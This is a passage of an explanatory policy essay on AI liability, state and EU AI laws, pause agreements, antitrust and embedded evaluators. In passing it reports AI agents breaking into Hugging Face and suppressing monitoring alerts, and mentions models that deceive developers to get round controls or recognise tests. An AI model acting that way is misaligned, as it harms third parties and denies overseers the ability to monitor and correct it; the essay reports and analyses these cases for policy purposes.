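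A tax on risk avoids the limit set by a company's assets more neatly. The company pays $10 billion at launch, whether or not an accident follows, and less if it lowers the risk. But the regulator has to estimate that risk, and most of the evidence would come from the company's own tests. If the regulator thinks the chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the tax falls to $1 billion. A tax would also let a rich company buy the right to endanger people who never agreed to it, which may be tolerable for pollution but hardly for a risk of extinction.

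### Paying somebody to check

Some proposals would give companies a defence in court if they pass an independent check. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have done this for developers certified by private bodies. Makers of medical devices already have similar protection. If the FDA has approved a high-risk device after a full review, patients cannot bring most state-law claims that its design was unsafe.

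Shielding certified companies from all liability would give developers a good reason to let outside evaluators in, but also a reason to do only what the check requires. If the check missed a danger, the victims would bear the loss. A safer compromise would protect a certified company only from punitive damages, so that it still had to compensate the people it injured.

The organisations that check AI developers need incentives too. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each developer must hire one of them. Amodei suggests such a market in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as an alternative to a government agency modelled on the aviation regulator.

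Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market of private regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails easily, because companies adjust their behaviour to the regulator they have. A thorough regulator earns nothing because its companies behave well, while companies with a lazy regulator take risks that nobody catches. They recommend paying each regulator unless the government discovers that it missed something it should have caught.

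Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $1 million and the reward is $5 million. With bounties, a thorough regulator whose clients all behave loses $1 million on each, while a lazy one loses nothing. With the recommended scheme, the thorough regulator earns $4 million. The lazy one earns $5 million if nobody discovers what it missed, so being thorough pays only if the government discovers more than 20% of the failures a lazy regulator misses. That rate is plausible for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but much less plausible for a hidden fault that would cause a catastrophe once in a thousand launches. The result also comes from a model, and no country has yet tried such a market for AI.

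### The law in December 2026

| Law | Can a bad evaluation result oblige a company to wait? | Maximum fine | Fines so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework says so | $1 million per violation | None reported |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework says so | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet possible |
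| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, if the company or the European Commission judges the risk unacceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None reported |

SB 53 applies its strictest duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't itself order a delay, but a company violates it by breaking a promise in its framework to withhold a model at some threshold. A company that promised only to consider withholding the model can still release it once it has considered this.

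A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise in the better-known policy.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Only California's Attorney General can sue over such a violation, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private citizens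 cannot.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. New York weakened its law more than California did. The version passed by the New York legislature in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

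The European law is the only one of the three that comes close to requiring developers to wait. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Those that sign the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria set beforehand. Otherwise they must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model. Meta refused to sign. The companies still set and apply the criteria themselves, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand changes, order a model off the market and impose fines.

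The size of the fines matters as much as the wording of the laws. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $60 million by delaying a launch for a month. California would have to prove 60 separate violations for its fines to match that loss. The maximum European fine for this company is $1.5 billion, so even a 4% chance of paying it would equal an expected loss of $60 million.

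### California's case against OpenAI

In California's biggest case against a frontier developer, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. According to press reports, he did not use SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he counted 80 known incidents and relied on the much older law of public nuisance and on the state's Unfair Competition Law.

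SB 53 may well not cover the breach, although it was the clearest warning of the year. An event generally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in hurt nobody. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

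The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If a company gained $60 million by launching too early, taking that money away removes the incentive, even if nobody can put a value on the danger. This works only if the company expects to lose in court, because a 50% chance of keeping the money is still worth $30 million.

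The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is the economic case for liability. Attorney General Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on these claims, and a ruling could take years.

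### Amodei's speed limit

In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By June 2026 Amodei thought these were no longer enough and wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. The framework accompanying his essay would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

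His November essay goes further and asks Congress for five things:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.
- Government agencies or approved third parties test and audit models, with the power to block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit slows the use of AI to improve AI.
- Companies may train or deploy more capable models only once they have met matching safety standards.

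The last of these principles would make pacing a legal requirement. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants the government to have the authority to temporarily halt development as well as deployment. Under the second and last principles, a bad evaluation result could legally require a company to wait, and neither American state law does this by itself.

Under the speed limit Amodei proposes in his essay, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which is 16% to 23% of what he recommends for everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic's wait applies to any model that advances the frontier,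 and that Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage while its rivals are free to ignore it, so the gap is not necessarily hypocritical.

In a passage quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei calls the legal wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated its effect using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

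Amodei had argued in September for gaining an extra year or two. Scaling up the 60-day result, a one-year delay would need a wait of about

$$60 \times \frac{365}{126} \approx 174 \text{ days}$$

and probably more, because each day of waiting buys less delay at 60 days than at 14. These figures depend on one forecasting model, so the small size of the effect is more believable than the exact number of days. They also leave out what staff might learn by studying a new model before it starts work on the next one. Two weeks is enough to find some faults, though outside evaluators who already complain of having only days might not find it generous.

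A major advantage of a waiting period over a capability threshold is that it applies whatever the tests find, so a company gains nothing by failing to look for the capabilities. A company could still evade it by calling a new model an update or describing work on its successor as safety research. Congress would also have to define when training ends for models that developers keep training.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes several other critics who doubt the proposals or the company making them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically under these waiting periods. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval might only legitimise dangerous work. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence.

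Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes most of Amodei's essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says getting his principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests a good test of this, which is for somebody to write the strong bill the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

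Amodei is more cautious about liability than Weil. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he says companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is negligence rather than strict liability. He also says that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone cannot make AI safe. Mowshowitz agrees with the last two points. They are right that liability is not enough, because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay all the damages it owes.

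### When the law punishes knowledge

Penalties can also make companies less willing to find out what their models can do. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and the fault has a 20% chance of causing an accident. A free and perfect test would reveal the fault, and fixing it would cost $50 million. The courts charge a company $100 million for an accident it didn't foresee, but $500 million if it knew about the fault and launched anyway. The second column shows what the company should expect to pay, and the third shows what it should expect if the courts charged $500 million in either case:

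| Choice | Lower penalty for ignorance | Same penalty either way |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $2 million | $10 million |
| Test, and fix any fault | $5 million | $5 million |
| Test, and launch regardless | $10 million | $10 million |

If a company faces a lower penalty for a fault it didn't know about, it skips even a free test of its model, but if the penalty is the same whether or not it knew, it runs the test and fixes the fault. This is a strong argument for strict liability, under which not knowing about the fault is no defence, provided that the company can afford to pay the penalty.

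Legal liability can discourage companies from finding things out. American courts can triple the damages if a company knowingly infringes a patent, and in 2008 the law professor Mark Lemley described how some companies tell their engineers not to read patents. Fear of lawsuits also affects what people write. When a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had kept an illegal monopoly, he noted that it had trained staff to avoid certain phrases and had for years deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default. Neither case involved safety tests, and AI developers have other reasons to test, such as wanting a product that works. But their engineers could similarly learn to avoid writing that a system is dangerous.

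California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a company's published safety findings can be used against it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that published neither would have given him less to quote. But he also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and of leaving detailed questions unanswered, so withholding information carries legal risk too. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 the day after the suit but must have written most of it earlier, so its 2027 system cards will be better evidence of whether the lawsuit has made the company more guarded.

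SB 53 similarly discourages companies from making precise promises. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise trigger carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. The possibility of a fine also adds to the existing incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. The law provides some protection against concealment. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their publications for five years, and protects staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. But the main whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with such risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's general law.

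Rules in other fields reduce the legal risk of disclosing problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the fine if a company discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and repairs the damage. In aviation, federal accident investigators' reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could cover near misses that developers report promptly, and a separate fine for skipping required tests would discourage developers from avoiding tests that might reveal problems. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but does not bar their use as evidence in court.

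## Agreements between companies to slow down

A company that halts a model after a bad test may lose customers to rivals that carry on. It would lose fewer if the rivals had promised to halt too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in 2023, which they called coordinated pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

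1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

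The shared pause makes it cheaper for a company to admit that its model has failed. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $1 billion by halting and $2 billion by hiding a real danger admits the failure only when it thinks the danger is at least 50% likely. If $600 million of that $1 billion is business that would go to rivals, and the rivals halt too, the cost of halting falls to $400 million and the threshold falls to 20%.

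The drawback is that every developer also has to stop for the others' false alarms. If five developers each test two models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of failing a safe model, the chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

compared with about 10% for a developer that stops only for its own tests. A quick second test before any long pause would prevent many of these.

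The effect of such an agreement also depends heavily on which models count as "similar". Suppose the leading developer's model fails an evaluation, the investigation takes three months, and the nearest rival is two months behind. If the rival may continue until its own model fails, it catches up, and the leader loses its lead by being honest. If the rival has to stop at once, the leader keeps its lead, but the rival must hold back a model that nobody has found dangerous.

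Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses each under American competition law:

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, because the contract limits what competitors produce |
| Mutual auditor | Each company's own contract with a shared auditor, which tells all of them when any model fails | Lower than for a contract between rivals, but still considerable |
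| Pausing requirement | The law | None |

OpenAI's charter contains a promise similar to a voluntary agreement to slow down. If a careful project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. But the charter doesn't define a careful project or specify who decides that one is close, so no rival can rely on the promise.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

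The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the measures that would make a pause work (firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating) are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

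Safety may not be a valid defence if companies that agree to slow down are sued under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never dealt with them. But their lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages. A sympathetic federal government couldn't prevent this, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue.

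*Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, published by Prothom Alo, reports that Amodei wants targeted exemptions from antitrust rules. Felstead suggests extending a 1993 law, which protects joint research but not limits on output, to cover safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance about the risks of frontier models. This exemption would protect the notice to rivals in the third step of coordinated pausing, but it may not cover the pause itself. A law requiring the pause would be simplest, because companies would be complying with the law rather than agreeing among themselves to pause.

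The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a legal exemption before giving the public more confidence in its safety work. He is probably right about most kinds of cooperation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic openly ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. A mutual promise to stop carries much more legal risk, although a company that would rather not stop may also use the law as an excuse.

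### Five initiatives in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter and no company paused. In 2026 the developers themselves began asking for a way to slow down together, but none of these initiatives specifies a test result that would make anyone stop:

| Initiative | Who backed it | What it commits them to | What follows a bad test result |
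|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, 4 June | Anthropic | Nothing binding; it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did | Nothing specified |
| Staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Nothing; it asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing down | Nothing specified |
| Amodei's plan, 12 September | Anthropic; OpenAI promised to take the first step | Giving outside evaluators access like an employee's | Evaluators report incidents, but cannot order a halt |
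| White House accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company must fix the problem, but need not pause |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing, shared warnings and ways to shut models down | Warnings about serious incidents, but no common limit that requires a halt |

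In its June statement, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads the field. Quartz reported that the company wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Anthropic said that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but did not propose any. Its offer to stop if others did has the same weakness as its February policy on safeguards, because companies could all make that offer without any of them having to stop.

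The staff letter had unusually senior signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted only the option of a pause. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman says OpenAI helped with the wording. The letter is therefore better evidence that staff and management agreed than that staff were putting pressure on their employers.

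In September Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments such as China's. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, because the others need partners. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan, but Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Musk wants rivals to examine each other's models before release, while Hassabis wants an industry standards body to test them. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also learn each other's commercial secrets and could exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor. A standards body would avoid much of both problems if it had its own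 testers.

The White House accord is one page long. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its promise that companies will build controls to stop their models from hacking into systems, and its suggestion that the measures might later become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

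Microsoft did sign the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron organised. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in one public place. That could be the Call's most useful promise, because companies can't use a common trigger for pausing until they can compare results. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Call sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Call, so these modest promises don't cover all the leading developers.

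Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the Call's contents, but he told Global News that such promises fail when no regulator follows them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

### What evaluators inside a company can confirm

Even a precise promise to pause achieves little if companies can break it unnoticed. Anthropic warned in its June statement that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The economic models of hidden progress support the same conclusion.

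But the checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a company secretly keeps 10% of its computing power working during a six-month pause. If progress is proportional to computing power, it gains

$$0.10 \times 182 \approx 18 \text{ days}$$

It would probably gain somewhat more, because researchers would save their best ideas for the scarce computers. Even so, a rival might risk falling a few weeks behind if the pause removed a serious danger, though it would be much less likely to risk falling six months behind.

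Amodei's main answer to this problem is embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. With access to job schedules, computing logs and internal messages, they could probably confirm that a particular training run had stopped, that staff ran the tests the company described, and that managers heard about a bad result before the launch. An outside tester with a few days' access to a finished model can do almost none of this.

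Evaluators checking an agreement to slow down would find it hard to show that a company had no undisclosed training runs. The company could rent computers through a subsidiary, or describe forbidden work as maintenance of an older model. Evaluators could look for signs of this in electricity bills, chip purchases and payments to cloud providers, but only if they had access to the company's finances. They also can't conclude that a model is safe just because the company followed its procedures. Models sometimes recognise tests, and METR and Anthropic have disagreed about what the same evidence showed.

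Giving evaluators the same access as employees does not guarantee that they will notice a failure. Anthropic had thousands of employees, yet its biological filters failed to run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months. Evaluators have an advantage over employees because checking is their whole job and their careers don't depend on the next launch.

Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but that precedent is mixed. A 2009 review led by the finance professor David Beim found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervisors were too deferential to banks. AI evaluators may be under more pressure to be agreeable than bank supervisors, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would a contract that lets them publish their reasons if the company ends their access.

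A company's independence can also be less clear than it looks. Hugging Face, one of the victims of OpenAI's agents, asked to join Anthropic's programme. Earlier that month, Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies train more models.

Amodei says Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November. If one evaluator worked inside several companies, it could confirm to each that the others had stopped, without revealing launch dates or research results. It would then resemble the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version, although none of the companies has promised to pause when such an auditor reports a failure.

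### Do recruits, customers and the press reward caution?

Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards, in what he calls a "race to the top", which would make formal agreements less necessary. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

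Some public evidence is consistent with this. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But they may have moved for money, interesting work or a fast-growing company rather than for safety, and the figure doesn't separate these reasons. A survey of candidates who turned down offers, run by someone other than the employers, would be a much better test.

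Companies may also adopt safety practices because a competitor has. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic published the first one. On the day Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them. But these decisions had other causes too. Governments persuaded 16 companies to promise safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which probably explains many of the later ones. OpenAI was still recovering from the Hugging Face breach when Altman made that promise, and it had its own reasons to want public trust.

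Companies also copy looser practices. Anthropic, for example, followed Google DeepMind in making some safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic drew far more criticism for this because it was withdrawing a firmer promise. If journalists criticise companies more for breaking a promise than for never making one, companies have a reason to promise less.

The evidence about customers is even weaker. Anthropic told investors that new models drive demand, which gives companies a reason to release them quickly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in September that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. If he is right, companies can profit from frightening customers whether or not they slow down.

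The race to the top probably works for practices that are visible and easy to adopt, like publishing a framework or letting evaluators in. Nobody has shown that it works for long delays, which rivals have the least reason to copy.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the companies that want to bend competition rules "a cartel by any other name". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and about to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but he doubts the industry should be allowed to police itself.

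Whether a slowdown benefits the leading companies depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If every company has to halve its speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead lasts longer. If every company has to stop at the same level of capability until safeguards are ready, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's November proposals include both kinds. A capability limit is fairer to followers, provided they can afford the safety work needed to move past it.

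Gomez has a commercial interest, because his company, Cohere, is a smaller competitor. Cohere signed the Paris Call, which involves governments and does not ask for an exemption from competition law. This suggests that he objects mainly to leading companies writing the rules. Having a regulator or legislature set the limits would answer most of his objection and much of Karpf's, though large companies could still lobby for rules that suit them.

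### Chinese developers

American companies that slow down may also lose ground to Chinese ones. Amodei accepts this, and says that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but he thinks the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so democracies could gain at most about a year without falling behind, and less if they wanted to keep some of the lead. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow Chinese developers, such as the tighter chip controls that Amodei also wants.

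The American lead may be less fragile than this suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would also slow somewhat if American developers did. How much they would slow depends on how far they can advance by themselves, which is hard to judge while they have American models to learn from.

An agreement with China looks difficult. When Trump announced the accord, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is easy to understand when a request for a joint slowdown comes with a request for tighter chip controls. But in September the US and Chinese governments took a small step towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which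 could eventually be used to give the kind of notice that a coordinated pause requires.

### Signing and racing

The signatories have kept releasing models. Anthropic announced two on the day of the Paris Call, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about a week later. Neither company broke a promise, because nothing they had signed limited their releases. But both had also held models back that autumn, and Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else.

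David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, asked why companies that fear superintelligence don't simply agree not to build it. He thinks demanding particular regulations first will look like blackmail. His question is fair, but the agreement he suggests carries more antitrust risk than any other form of pause, and it would still need a way to catch companies that break it.

Companies could still do more without an exemption. Each could decide independently which test result would make it stop, publish that result in precise terms, and let its embedded evaluators report whether it stopped. If several companies chose similar limits, each would have some reason to expect the others to stop, although none could force them to.
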